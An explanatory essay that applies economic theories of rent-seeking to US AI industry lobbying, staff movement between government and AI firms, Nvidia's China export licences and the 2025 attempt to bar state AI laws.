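# AI industry lobbying and campaign spending as evidence of rent-seeking

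## What rent-seeking is and what would count as evidence of it

Since 2023, AI companies and their investors have sharply increased their spending to influence the United States government. They pay registered lobbyists and hire people from government. Since 2025 they have also funded super PACs, political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not coordinate with candidates. The policies at issue include a proposed moratorium that would have barred states from enforcing their own AI laws for several years. Economists use the term rent-seeking, which has a fairly precise meaning, for spending resources to win favourable policy instead of producing something of value. A large political budget is not by itself rent-seeking.

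Rent-seeking means spending resources to obtain or protect economic rents through politics, which moves wealth without creating it. Econlib's *Gordon Tullock*, a short biography of the economist who first worked out the idea, defines economic rent as what producers get minus the least they would have accepted to produce. In politics, the term is narrower and means income above what a competitive market would pay, created by a government decision. An import quota creates such rents, and so can a rule that only the largest firms can afford to follow.

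### Where the idea comes from

In *The Welfare Costs of Tariffs, Monopolies, and Theft* (1967, reprinted 2008), Tullock argued that the extra money customers pay a monopolist has a cost to society, because people use up real resources trying to get it. Economists had treated that money as only a transfer. The cost they counted was the value lost when a monopolist raised its price and some customers stopped buying (the "deadweight loss"). By that measure, monopoly hardly mattered: Arnold Harberger had put the American loss at roughly 0.1% of national product.

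In *The Origin Rent-Seeking Concept*, Tullock (2003) restated the argument with an example. A firm would earn $100 in monopoly profit if its competitors left the industry, and it spends $99 to force them out. Its accounts then show a profit of only $1, so a statistician looking for monopoly profit would find almost none. Theft has the same structure, since burglars invest in stealing and householders invest in locks. In *The Cost of Transfers*, Tullock (1971) applied the same point to government redistribution, where people spend money both to obtain transfers and to prevent them.

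Anne Krueger coined the term "rent-seeking" in *The Political Economy of the Rent-Seeking Society* (1974), which studied licences to import goods under a quota. Where governments allocated licences in proportion to factory capacity, firms built factories they did not need. Where officials decided case by case, firms paid for trips to the capital, bribed officials, or hired them when they retired, an early description of the revolving door. Krueger put the rents available in India in 1964 at 7.3% of national income, and those from Turkish import licences in 1968 at about 15% of national product. These figures measure the value of the rents, not what anyone spent to win them. She conceded that the intensity of the competition was very hard to observe, and inferred it from the size of the rents.

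In *The Social Costs of Monopoly and Regulation*, a 1974 working paper published in 1975, Posner assumed that firms keep spending to get a monopoly until the last dollar adds just one dollar to its expected value, so that their total spending equals the value of the monopoly. The cost to society is then the deadweight loss plus the entire transfer from consumers to the monopolist. With Harberger's figures, this assumption raises the cost of monopoly from 0.1% to about 3.4% of national product. Posner did not trust the result because Harberger had inferred monopoly prices from high profits, which disappear if firms spend them on getting the monopoly. He thought it was better to study regulated industries, where an agency limits entry.

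### The contest model

Whether firms really spend the whole prize depends on how many of them compete and on what money can buy. Tullock put this into a model in 1980, and Corchón, in *The theory of contests*, surveys the literature that grew from it. Each player i spends an amount x_i trying to win a prize worth V, and nobody gets the money back. A player's chance of winning is its share of all the spending:

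p_i = x_i / (x_1 + x_2 + … + x_n)

Its expected gain is p_i × V − x_i. An extra dollar improves the player's chances, but by less and less, and the player stops when one more dollar adds exactly one dollar of expected prize. If X is everybody's spending together, that happens when V(X − x_i)/X² = 1. With n equal players, X = nx, and so

x = V(n − 1)/n² for each player, and V(n − 1)/n in total.

If a government decision is worth $1 billion to whoever wins it, two equal firms will spend $250 million each, half the prize in total. Ten equal firms will spend $90 million each, or $900 million in total, and each can expect a net gain of only $10 million. As the number of firms grows, total spending approaches the full $1 billion, which is the total under Posner's assumption.

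In this model, spending rises in proportion to the stake. *Success functions in large contests*, a 2024 paper on contests with many winners, confirms that players in the classic Tullock contest spend the same share of the prize whatever its size. In the paper's own variant, where the cost of effort rises with the square of effort, the share grows with the prize. Corchón also gives a more general version with an exponent, ε, for how strongly spending affects the result, and equilibrium spending is proportional to ε. With the same $1 billion at stake, the two firms spend $250 million each if ε is 1 and $25 million each if it is 0.1. Low spending can therefore mean that money has little effect on the result. The fraction p_i can also stand for a share of the prize, which suits legislation, where each side often gets part of what it wanted.

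This assumes that the winner keeps the whole prize. Often a whole industry wants the same rule, and each firm would rather let the others pay to get it. Mancur Olson described this free-riding problem in 1965. Suppose the rule is worth $1 billion in total to ten equal firms and would cost a single opponent $1 billion. If the ten act as one, each side spends $250 million and has an even chance of winning. If they act separately, each counts only its own $100 million of benefit. By the same calculation, the ten together then spend about $8 million against the opponent's $83 million, and win one time in eleven. Trade associations exist partly to overcome this problem, which is smaller when one or two firms would take most of the benefit.

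Free-riding is worst among the general public. In *Law Proofing the Future*, Dickinson (2026) applies Olson's reasoning to AI and expects the largest technology companies to shape the rules meant to constrain them, because a bad rule benefits a few firms while its costs fall on everyone. He argues against technology-specific statutes in general, and he derives this prediction from theory.

### The Tullock paradox

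Actual political spending looks far too small to fit the model. Tullock asked why in 1972, when American campaigns cost about $200 million and hundreds of billions depended on federal policy. *Why Is There So Little Money in U.S. Politics?* (Ansolabehere, de Figueiredo and Snyder, 2002) returned to the question. Defence contractors and people associated with them gave $13.2 million to candidates and parties in 2000, when the government spent about $134 billion on defence procurement. On one earlier estimate, $192,000 in contributions from sugar producers in 1985 saved a programme worth more than $5 billion to them over five years. If contributions buy policy at such prices, firms should be giving much more. Yet 40% of the Fortune 500 did not have a PAC, a committee through which a company's managers give to candidates, and only 4% of PAC contributions came near the legal limit.

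Ansolabehere and colleagues argue that most political giving is a form of consumption, closer to a donation to public radio than to an investment. Individuals supplied nearly $2.4 billion of the $3 billion raised for the 2000 elections, at an average of about $115 each. Top executives at 12 large corporations gave about 0.05% of their pay, about the same share as the country as a whole. Contributions also seemed to have little effect on how legislators voted. Across nearly 40 earlier studies of votes in Congress, three in four estimates showed no significant effect of contributions, or an effect in the wrong direction. In their own data on House members' pro-business voting scores, an extra $60,000 from corporate PACs moved a score by at most 2 points out of 100, while a change of party moved it by more than 30. When they compared each legislator only with his or her own record over time,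 the effect of contributions disappeared.

This argument is persuasive about small donors and PACs, but less so about lobbying. *Which bills are lobbied?* (Slobozhan, Ormosi and Sharma, 2020) notes that more money is spent on lobbying than on campaign contributions, with lobbying spending at about $3.55 billion in 2010. Companies pay for lobbying themselves, and it is hard to see them doing so for enjoyment. Super PACs also did not exist in 2000, when PACs spent only $20 million on independent expenditures, meaning election spending for or against a named candidate that is not coordinated with any candidate.

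The best-known estimate on the other side concerns a tax holiday. American companies owed US tax on most foreign profits only when they brought the money home, and the American Jobs Creation Act of 2004 let them do so once at a rate of at most 5.25%. They had to disclose how much they brought back, so outsiders could calculate the benefit. *Measuring Rates of Return for Lobbying Expenditures* (Alexander, Mazza and Scholz, 2009) used audited tax disclosures to compare the companies' savings with their lobbying costs and found a return of more than $220 for every $1, or 22,000%. The blog post *$283M Lobbying Cost; $62B Benefit; ROI = 22,000%* (2009) put the totals at $283 million spent and $62 billion gained. Mazza told The Christian Science Monitor, for *Why do firms lobby?* (2009), that nobody knows whether such a return is the norm, since the benefit of lobbying is usually impossible to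 estimate.

The 22,000% figure comes from dividing tax savings by lobbying spending. Companies with the most cash abroad had the most to save and the most reason to lobby, so the figure includes savings that came from the cash rather than from lobbying. Chen, Gunny and Ramanna (2014) tried to isolate the effect of additional spending in *Return on political investment in the American Jobs Creation Act of 2004*. They predicted each firm's political spending partly from the ideology of the member of Congress it had historically given most to, reasoning that a firm with a conservative ally needs to spend less to get a tax cut. They then measured how the amount of money brought home varied with predicted spending. For the median firm, an extra $1 million of lobbying was associated with about $32 million in tax savings, which they regard as an upper bound.

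A ratio of 32 to 1 is still puzzling, though much less so. It also comes from a campaign that succeeded, in a year when Congress happened to have some $50 billion to distribute from repealing an illegal export subsidy. Companies could use the tax holiday whether or not they had lobbied, so even the better estimate does not show that a firm's own lobbying produced its savings.

### Other readings of the same spending

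A company seeking a rent may file the same lobbying reports as one seeking something else. Richard Hall and Alan Deardorff argued in 2006 that lobbying is mostly a "legislative subsidy", in which lobbyists supply research, drafting and political intelligence to legislators who already agree with them and are short of staff. On this account, lobbyists should spend their time on allies and don't need to change anyone's vote. Their help may well improve policy, particularly on a technical subject, but it may also let a friendly legislator deliver a rent more efficiently. Evidence that lobbyists supply information therefore doesn't show whether they are seeking rents.

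Slobozhan and colleagues accept that not all lobbying is rent-seeking, but suggest that intense lobbying is more likely to be. Their software could tell lobbied bills from others by the text alone with 78% accuracy, rising to 88% for the most heavily lobbied bills. It is not clear that this accuracy has much to do with rents. Lobbyists work on health and tax bills and mostly ignore commemorations, and these kinds of bills would be worded differently even if no one were seeking rents.

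Fred McChesney argued that politicians can extract money from firms by threatening them with a costly rule and charging them for not carrying out the threat. Ansolabehere and colleagues describe models of this type, in which legislators raise very large sums without changing policy much. *What Is the Place of Corporate Money in Democratic Politics?* (Ansolabehere 2013) contrasts these models with the opposite case, in which many politicians compete for one firm's support and the firm gets a great deal for very little. Defensive spending is still a waste in Tullock's sense, like the householder's spending on locks, but a firm protecting ordinary competitive income from a bad law is not protecting a rent.

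Spending in favour of regulation can be rent-seeking too. A firm may welcome a rule that costs it money if the rule costs its competitors more, a strategy economists call raising rivals' costs. A fixed compliance cost of $10 million is a minor expense for a company with billions in revenue but could bankrupt a start-up. So whether an AI company supports or opposes a law is weak evidence of its motives.

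Finally, the people spending the money may believe that the policy is right. Sincerity is hard to check, and it would not rule out rent-seeking, because an executive can believe that what benefits the company also benefits the country. Krueger observed that most people do not perceive themselves as rent seekers.

### Four tests

Since motives are out of reach, the cases have to turn on things that leave a record.

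1. Does the policy sought transfer value or create it? Many policies do some of each. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, proposes that AI developers who meet a certified standard of care should be protected from lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models. If certification prevents more harm than the threat of lawsuits would have, that creates value. If it does not, it moves the cost of accidents from developers to victims. The answer depends on what one takes the proper rule to be in the first place, and people will disagree about that.

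2. Does spending follow the stake? Firms with more to gain should spend more, and spending should climb as a valuable decision approaches and fall off once it is settled. Spending that merely keeps pace with a company's income looks more like consumption. A good fit here is still compatible with defence against a threat.

3. Does the benefit go to the spender in particular? A firm that pays for a rule helping everyone equally is doing something the free-riding argument says it should avoid, which is some evidence of conviction or of a well-run coalition. A rule that favours the spender over its competitors points towards rent-seeking.

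4. Did the outcome follow the spending? The order of events is not enough, because officials might have done the same thing anyway. Failure is not an acquittal either: in the contest between two equal firms, one of them spends $250 million and loses. It does count against the claim that money decides policy.

A rise in spending does not by itself meet any of these tests. An AI company might double its lobbying spending because it doubled in size, or because legislators who had ignored it began writing bills about it. The total does not show which policy the company wanted or who would have gained from it. Linking the spending to the company's stake in a decision also requires an estimate of what the decision was worth to the company, and linking it to the outcome requires some idea of what officials would have done without the money.

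## Federal lobbying and the exchange of staff since 2023

Most of what outsiders know about AI lobbying comes from the quarterly reports required by the Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995. A lobbying firm reports its income from each client, and an organisation with its own lobbyists reports its total lobbying expenses, rounded to the nearest $10,000. The reports also list the lobbyists, the bills and subjects they worked on, and the chambers of Congress and agencies they contacted. They do not divide the money among those subjects, so no filing shows how much anyone spent on AI. For example, Meta reported a single total of $6.5 million for the last quarter of 2025, when it lobbied on children's online safety, AI regulation and AI chip exports, according to Axios' *Meta outspends Big Tech peers on lobbying again* (2026).

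A client also does not have to disclose which side of a bill it took or which officials its lobbyists met. Employees who spend less than 20% of their working time on lobbying do not have to register, so a chief executive can lobby the president without doing so. A company's reported total includes its payments to outside firms, which report the same money as income, so adding the two totals counts that money twice.

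### How many organisations lobby on AI

According to *AI Lobby Expands*, OpenSecrets, a nonprofit that tracks money in politics, counts AI lobbying clients by searching filings for "AI" and "artificial intelligence". It found 458 in 2023, 648 in 2024 and 774 in 2025. ABC News' *The AI industry uses a light lobbying touch to educate Congress* gives 460 for 2023 and puts the rise since 2022 at over 190%, which implies about 158 clients in 2022. The widely repeated 141% increase for 2024, reported in *AI companies upped their federal lobbying spend in 2024 amid regulatory uncertainty* (2025), is wrong because 648 is 141% of 458, which makes the increase 41%. Growth slowed to 19% in 2025.

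The advocacy group Public Citizen reports higher numbers. Its latest count, *Generative Influence* (Tanglis and O'Grady 2026), found more than 1,000 clients in 2025, up from just over 300 in 2022. It also found that 3,570 lobbyists worked on AI at least once in 2025, or 26% of all federal lobbyists, up from 11% in 2022. Corporations or their trade groups accounted for 82% of the 6,110 pairings of a lobbyist with a client.

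The search terms explain only part of the gap. Tanglis and O'Grady also searched for data centres, autonomous vehicles, facial recognition and large language models, but nine in ten of the lobbyists they counted mentioned AI itself. An earlier Public Citizen count that left out data centres still found 566 clients in 2023, as The Hill reported. Public Citizen also merges subsidiaries with their parent companies, which should have made its count lower.

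A lobbyist who mentions AI once among twenty other subjects counts as an AI lobbyist. The US Chamber of Commerce had the most in 2025, with 91. Intuit, which sells tax software, had 51 and Google 45, while the American Hospital Association had as many as Nvidia. Software and services companies made up only 30% of the corporate client-lobbyist pairings. A hospital group may want Medicare to pay for diagnostic software, and a retailer may want to know whether it can use AI to screen job applicants. The counts are decent evidence that many organisations came to think federal AI policy would affect them, starting in 2023 after three flat years, but they provide very little evidence about whether those organisations were seeking rents.

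### What the companies spent

The record for individual companies is better but still messy. The table shows their reported spending in millions of dollars. The 2025 and 2026 figures come mostly from Axios' quarterly reviews of the filings and from Issue One, a nonprofit that campaigns against the influence of money in politics.

| Company | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | First half of 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
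| OpenAI | 0.26 | 1.76 | 3.0 | 2.2 |
| Anthropic | 0.28 | 0.72 | 3.1 | 3.5 |
| Nvidia | – | 0.64 | 4.9 | 2.5 |
| Meta | 19.3 | 24.2 | 26.3 | 13.1 |

Other published figures differ. PYMNTS's *AI Regulations Bring Deluge of Lobbying Efforts to DC* cites Financial Times figures showing that OpenAI spent $380,000 in 2023 and $1.8 million in the first half of 2025. OpenAI's for-profit company reported $1.18 million for that half. Its nonprofit arm files separately, and Axios' *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying spending as more industries shell out* (2025) reports that it spent another $150,000 in the second quarter, which explains some of the difference. For Anthropic, the Washington Examiner's *AI giant’s lobbyist spending exploded as it clashed with Trump administration* gives $1.18 million and $1.1 million for the last two quarters of 2025, while Axios gives $1 million and $840,000. Differences like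 these could arise if some totals include outside firms' reports as well as the company's own.

The same problem probably affects the newest figures. *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*, from the reporting arm of the Project On Government Oversight (POGO, October 2026), reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million in the third quarter of 2026, 61% more than a year earlier and 23% more than in the second quarter. That implies a second-quarter total of $6.1 million, but the amounts in Issue One's *Lobbying Disclosures Reveal Big Tech Spends More Than $230,000 per Day* (2026) add up to only $4.4 million. POGO's growth rates are usable, but its total should not be added to the table. Meta spent $5.9 million in the third quarter, according to *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026).

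Industry-wide totals are even less reliable, because whoever compiles them must decide how much of each client's spending to attribute to AI. Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead* says lobbyists received almost $130 million for AI work in 2025, including a record $37.2 million in the fourth quarter. Oprysko (2026), in *K-Street AI Spending Boom Fueled by Startups and Big Tech*, also drawing on Bloomberg Government, gives $53 million for the first quarter of 2026, up 36% from a year before. But that increase implies about $39 million in the first quarter of 2025, more than the record reported for the fourth. The two analyses must measure different things, so a growth rate can't be calculated from one to the other.

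Whichever series one uses, the sums are tiny compared with the companies' revenue. Xinhua reported that Nvidia's revenue was $115.8 billion in the quarter that ended in October 2026. At that rate, Nvidia took in the equivalent of the three companies' combined lobbying spending in under nine minutes. This is a more extreme case of the Tullock paradox than the defence contractors of 2000.

Nvidia spent more than seven times as much on lobbying in 2025 as in 2024, while its revenue grew by about two thirds, so revenue growth alone doesn't explain the increase. But some of the growth in lobbying comes from companies opening a Washington office. Issue One points out that Anthropic, Nvidia and OpenAI had no federal lobbyists four years earlier. Meta already had a large operation, and its spending rose by only 9% in 2025 and then fell slightly in the first half of 2026.

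Anthropic's quarterly spending tracks what it had at stake more closely, though that stake was defensive. It spent $360,000 in the first quarter of 2025 and almost $1.6 million a year later, when it was in a dispute with the Pentagon over which uses of its models it would allow in classified work. Its filing for that quarter lists defence procurement, supply chain risk and "acceptable use policy", according to Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026). In June 2026 the Commerce Department put export controls on Anthropic, which led to its models going offline, and the company spent nearly $2 million that quarter, as Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026) reports. A company trying to keep its products on the market is not obviously seeking a rent. POGO likewise connects the industry's rising budgets to the threat of regulation,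 noting that Congress had at least 99 AI bills before it, about half of them aimed at reducing harms.

### Nvidia and chip exports to China

Chip exports offer a better test because the benefit went largely to one firm. The United States restricted sales of the most advanced AI chips to China in October 2022, and Nvidia designed weaker chips that stayed within the limits, eventually the H20. In April 2025 the Trump administration began requiring a licence for the H20 too. Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for unsold stock and purchase commitments, and told investors it would lose about $8 billion of sales in the following quarter.

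Nvidia wanted looser export controls. Its lobbying filing for the third quarter of 2025 lists "export control reform", according to Axios' *Meta tops spending again as AI lobbying heats up* (2025). Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, argued publicly that the controls were giving the Chinese market to Huawei. Nvidia also opposed the GAIN AI Act, a bill that would have required American chipmakers to serve American buyers before foreign ones.

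Nvidia got most of what it asked for. In July 2025 the administration said it would license sales of the H20 chip to China, and in August it arranged to take 15% of the revenue. In December President Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell the H200, a much more powerful chip, to approved Chinese customers in return for 25% of the revenue. Bloomberg Government's *AI lobbying soars in Washington among big firms and upstarts* reports that Congress, meanwhile, left the export limits out of its annual defence bill. The permissions were worth less than they might seem, because Chinese authorities discouraged companies from buying the H20.

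*Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying* notes Nvidia's sevenfold increase in spending and says that big spenders "have been rewarded", citing the reversal on chips as an example. The quarterly figures make this doubtful, at least for the H20. Nvidia spent $940,000 in the first quarter of 2025 and $620,000 in the second, its lowest of the year. The H20 decision came two weeks after the second quarter ended. Axios remarked at the time that Nvidia was winning in Washington while spending less than other technology giants. Nvidia's spending tripled to $1.9 million in the third quarter, after the decision and while the GAIN AI Act was moving through the Senate, then fell to $1.4 million in the fourth. A company reacting to a threatening bill would spend this way. The bill failed, so lobbying may have helped there.

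There are other explanations for the licences. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, tied the H20 decision to a trade deal in which China would supply rare-earth magnets. David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, argued that Chinese developers who used American chips would stay dependent on American technology. The government also got a share of the revenue. And Huang could talk to Trump directly, which costs almost nothing and doesn't appear in lobbying totals. If that access mattered, Nvidia's lobbying budget greatly understates its political influence.

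It is clearer that Nvidia gained than that its gain was a *rent*. The policy also covered its competitor AMD, but Nvidia sells most of the world's AI chips, so the benefit was specific enough. However, the import licences that Krueger described were valuable because a quota kept other sellers out, whereas permission to export lets a company make sales it could have made without the controls. If the controls do little for national security, lifting them restores trade that the government had blocked, but if they do a lot, Nvidia profits by passing a risk on to the public. The revenue share also looks rather like the threats that McChesney described, in which officials impose a restriction and then charge for relief.

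Companies on the other side also had something to gain. Anthropic lobbied on the GAIN AI Act and supported it, and The Wall Street Journal reported in November 2025 that Microsoft and Amazon's cloud division also supported it. Both are large buyers of Nvidia's chips and would have had higher priority for them under the act. Anthropic says it favours export controls for national security reasons, but controls that leave Chinese developers short of chips also raise its rivals' costs. Who was rent-seeking therefore depends on how dangerous the exports are, which can't be determined from lobbying reports.

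### The revolving door

Officials and executives have moved between the government and the AI industry. Michael Kratsios was the US chief technology officer in Trump's first term, went to the data company Scale AI in 2021, and returned in March 2025 as director of the White House science office. Public Citizen counted 44 AI lobbyists for Scale AI in 2025, about as many as for Google. Sriram Krishnan left the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz at the end of 2024 to become a White House adviser on AI.

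David Sacks came from another venture firm, Craft Ventures, and kept working there. Federal law bars officials from taking part in decisions that affect their own finances unless they get a waiver. The White House gave Sacks one for cryptocurrency in March 2025 and one for AI that June, after he had sold some of his holdings. It said the rest were not substantial enough to affect his judgement. The New York Times reported in November 2025 that he still had stakes in 449 companies with ties to AI. Sacks denied that he was profiting from the job.

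Others moved from government to industry. Tarun Chhabra, who coordinated technology policy at President Biden's National Security Council and worked on the chip controls, joined Anthropic in 2025 to lead its national security policy. Elizabeth Kelly was the first director of the US AI Safety Institute, which tested Anthropic's and OpenAI's models before release. She left in February 2025 and joined Anthropic soon afterwards. *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying* notes that OpenAI hired a former Trump adviser. Rich Glick used to chair the federal commission that regulates electricity markets. Tanglis and O'Grady report that his consulting firm now represents the Data Center Coalition, whose members include OpenAI and Anthropic, in setting the rules of the power market that covers 13 states. Lobbying data does not include that work.

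The ethics rules cover only part of this exchange of staff. For a year, a new official must normally stay out of contracts, lawsuits and similar matters in which a former employer is a party, but national AI policy is too general to count. A senior official who leaves may not contact their old agency on an employer's behalf for a year, but may advise the employer on how to do so. According to Issue One, Huang, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg, Oracle's Larry Ellison and Marc Andreessen of Andreessen Horowitz sit on a White House AI advisory council while still running their companies.

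*Revolving Door Lobbyists* (Blanes i Vidal, Draca and Fons-Rosen, 2012) tried to separate the value of former officials' connections from that of their knowledge. It tracked the revenue of lobbyists who had once worked for a senator. When the senator left office, these lobbyists lost the connection but kept their knowledge of policy and procedure. Their revenue fell immediately and permanently by 24%, and by more if the senator had sat on powerful committees. So clients do pay for access, but the roughly three quarters of revenue that remained could reflect expertise or other connections.

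Bertrand, Bombardini and Trebbi reached a compatible result in *Is It Whom You Know or What You Know?* (2014). When politicians they knew changed committees, lobbyists tended to follow them and take up new subjects, which would be unusual for specialists. The study also found a group of experts to whom politicians of both parties listened, but lobbyists earned a more consistent premium for connections than for expertise.

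Defenders of the exchange say that the government needs people who understand AI, and that most such people have worked for AI companies. This argument is serious because an agency that refused to hire from the industry would have trouble judging what the industry told it. The timing of Anthropic's hires is also more consistent with hiring for expertise than for access, since Chhabra and Kelly arrived just as their party lost the White House, when their connections there were least useful. The same reasoning about timing counts against OpenAI's hire, and it does not address the objection to Sacks, which concerned his investments.

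### Who supplies the information

The informational account of lobbying holds that companies influence policy mainly by supplying facts. If that is right, it matters which facts they supply. Wei, Ezell, Gabrieli and Deshpande (2024), in *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, interviewed 17 AI policy experts about how the industry might capture regulation, or turn it towards private ends. Fifteen mentioned agenda-setting, or influence over which problems officials work on, and 13 mentioned direct advocacy. Ten mentioned companies' influence over academic research, and nine mentioned their control of information. These are the impressions of a small group, so they suggest which channels to examine but don't measure each channel's effect.

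*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) examined one of these channels, the written comments that federal agencies usually have to invite before they issue a rule and that anyone may send. The researchers collected 2,664 substantial comments on 40 proposed rules and requests for information about AI, used a language model to extract every source cited in them, and sorted the commenters by type. At equal length, business comments cited less evidence than others, while universities, governments and civil society groups cited significantly more research and law. If companies were overwhelming regulators with technical material, their comments should have cited the most evidence. Tran and colleagues conclude that there is little support for the idea that comments *alone* let companies capture regulators through information.

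However, a citation count leaves out firsthand information, which may be the companies' main advantage. A developer can describe how its own model behaves, or what a rule would cost it, without citing anyone, and regulators may value this more than a reference to a published paper. Tran and colleagues mention a survey of 115 former environmental regulators who prized data and technical recommendations. It is also unclear how much comments matter. Tran and colleagues describe a study of 854 federal rules in which about two thirds of agencies' references to comments came with no change to the binding text, and agencies often cited well-resourced groups while rejecting their requests.

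## The attempt to bar state AI laws, 2025 to 2026

Since 2023, the AI industry's most ambitious request to Congress has been preemption, meaning a federal rule that overrides or forbids state laws on the same subject. Congress has passed few AI laws, so most AI-specific rules come from the states. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group for technology companies, counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025 and 131 enacted, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

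### The moratorium

The first attempt was a short passage in President Trump's 2025 budget bill. It would have barred state and local governments for ten years from enforcing any law "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems, as quoted in the *Guide to Congress’ proposed 10-year moratorium on state AI laws*. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *AI Law Preemption Report* (2025) lists the exceptions, which included criminal laws, generally applicable laws and measures that helped companies deploy AI. A state could still have prosecuted someone for fraud committed with a chatbot, but it could not have required the chatbot's developer to publish a safety plan. The bill did not replace the state rules with federal ones.

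The House passed the bill by 215 votes to 214 on May 22, 2025 (Sullivan, 2025, *A Federal AI Power Move... without a Real Preemption Clause*). The AI section was only about 450 words long, according to Tuquero (2025), and the Republican Marjorie Taylor Greene had not noticed it. She later said she would have voted no, which would have been enough to defeat the bill.

Senate Republicans were using reconciliation, which lets a budget bill pass by simple majority but excludes provisions that affect the budget only incidentally. So Ted Cruz, who chaired the Commerce Committee, made the ban a condition of federal broadband money from the BEAD programme. A late-June version renamed the ban a "temporary pause", still ten years long, and added $500 million in funding. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, notes that these changes satisfied the Senate's parliamentarian.

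Senators disagreed about how much money states would put at risk by refusing the AI condition. Cruz said only the new $500 million was at risk, and Insurance Journal (2025) described the bill that way. Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, argued in *Impacts of Section 0012 AI Moratorium Provisions on BEAD Funding* that the whole $42.45 billion programme was. States had received their allocations but had not yet passed the money on to broadband companies, and the bill would have stopped them from doing so until they certified compliance. The federal government could also have taken back an allocation and reissued it with the AI condition attached. Utah would have risked $317 million to keep enforcing laws such as its requirement that businesses disclose when a customer is talking to an AI. If Cantwell was right, the condition would have been nearly as strong as a ban.

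Republicans held 53 seats, so four defections would defeat the provision if every Democrat opposed it. Cruz negotiated with Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, whose state protects musicians against AI imitations of their voices. Inside Privacy's *Senate Nixes State AI Enforcement Moratorium for Now* describes their compromise, which cut the moratorium to five years and exempted state laws on child safety and people's likenesses if they did not put an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI. MeriTalk's *Senate Overwhelmingly Strikes AI Regulation Moratorium From Bill* reports that Blackburn soon withdrew from the deal, saying the text could still let large technology companies exploit "kids, creators, and conservatives". She and Cantwell then offered an amendment to remove the moratorium, and the Senate adopted it by 99 to 1 on July 1, with Cruz in favor and only Thom Tillis of North Carolina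 against.

### Who lobbied, and how hard

OpenAI had asked the White House in March 2025 for relief from state AI bills, and Google had asked for a national framework to prevent a patchwork of state laws. INCOMPAS, a trade association led by the former congressman Chip Pickering, lobbied the Senate for the ban on behalf of members including Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Google, according to PYMNTS's *Tech Giants Seek 10-Year Freeze on State AI Rules*. Trade associations are the usual way to keep firms from free-riding on each other's lobbying. Microsoft's chief scientist, Eric Horvitz, publicly criticised the ban. Andreessen Horowitz wanted Congress to govern how companies develop models and states to police harmful uses.

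Opposition to the moratorium was unusually broad. Cantwell's list of opponents in the Senate Commerce Committee's *New Cruz Budget Reconciliation Bill Same as the Old* (2025) includes 40 state attorneys general, 260 state lawmakers, the conservative Heritage Foundation, the Teamsters union and Encode AI, a youth-led group. Seventeen Republican governors, the children's advocacy group Common Sense Media and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA also objected. Trade groups for film studios and record labels were lobbying that quarter for a federal law against unauthorised digital replicas of people, but that alone doesn't show they opposed the moratorium.

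Anthropic was the exception among the leading developers. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in The New York Times that ten years was too long to bar state AI laws when the technology was changing so fast, and proposed a federal transparency standard instead. Anthropic's lobbying spending also grew fastest. Axios reports that the company spent $910,000 in the second quarter of 2025, up from $360,000, and lobbied on the budget bill's AI provisions. Spending by OpenAI's for-profit company rose from $560,000 to $620,000, and Andreessen Horowitz's rose from $650,000 to $790,000.

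These two supporters of the moratorium barely increased their spending as the vote approached, though they should have increased it sharply if companies spend according to what they have at stake. Their filings may omit much of their lobbying, since they leave out trade associations and conversations between executives and the president. Anthropic's increase is also ambiguous, because the company was lobbying on export controls too and its spending rose again after the moratorium failed.

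### What a defeat by 99 to 1 shows

Six days before the vote, Bloomberg Government's *AI Titans Flex Clout to Leverage Tax Bill to Override State Laws* (2025) called the industry's success in getting the ban into the bill "a stunning demonstration of their ascendant influence in Washington". The vote makes that look foolish, but the opposition was weaker than the margin suggests. Once Blackburn withdrew, the provision was likely to lose, so its supporters had little reason to go on record for an unpopular cause. Cruz voted against his own proposal but had not changed his mind about it. That November, the Center for American Progress (2025) noted that he had already pledged to bring it back.

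The industry had enough influence to put the ban into a bill that Republicans badly wanted to pass, and to get it through the House. Its money was not enough to keep the ban there once the opponents had organised. Attorneys general were defending their own powers, governors their broadband money, and performers their income. Each group had a concentrated interest and an existing organisation to pursue it, so they were not really the scattered public that Olson's theory predicts will lose to a few firms with a lot at stake.

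### The defence bill and the executive order

Quinlan (2025) reported in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* that House Republican leaders tried to revive preemption in November 2025. They considered attaching it to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. Trump called publicly for a single federal standard, while 36 attorneys general wrote to oppose a ban. In early December Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, conceded that the defence bill was the wrong place for preemption.

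Trump signed an executive order on December 11, 2025. An executive order cannot repeal state laws, so *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025) uses lawsuits and federal funding to put pressure on states. It directs the attorney general to form a task force solely to challenge state AI laws in court, and the Commerce Department to list state AI laws it considers "onerous". States with laws on the list lose access to the part of their federal broadband (BEAD) money not needed for building networks, as far as federal law allows. Agencies must also consider withholding other discretionary grants unless a state agrees not to enforce such laws while it receives the money.

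The order therefore revived a funding condition much like the one the Senate had removed five months earlier. It also gave David Sacks, the White House adviser with investments in AI companies, a say in which state laws to challenge. An industry that loses in Congress can evidently still get something from the executive branch, where it has to persuade far fewer people. But the industry's lobbying may not have caused the order, since Trump had begun dismantling his predecessor's AI policy in his first week in office and might have acted anyway. Under the order, officials are also not to propose preempting otherwise lawful state rules on child safety, one of the issues that had helped defeat the moratorium.

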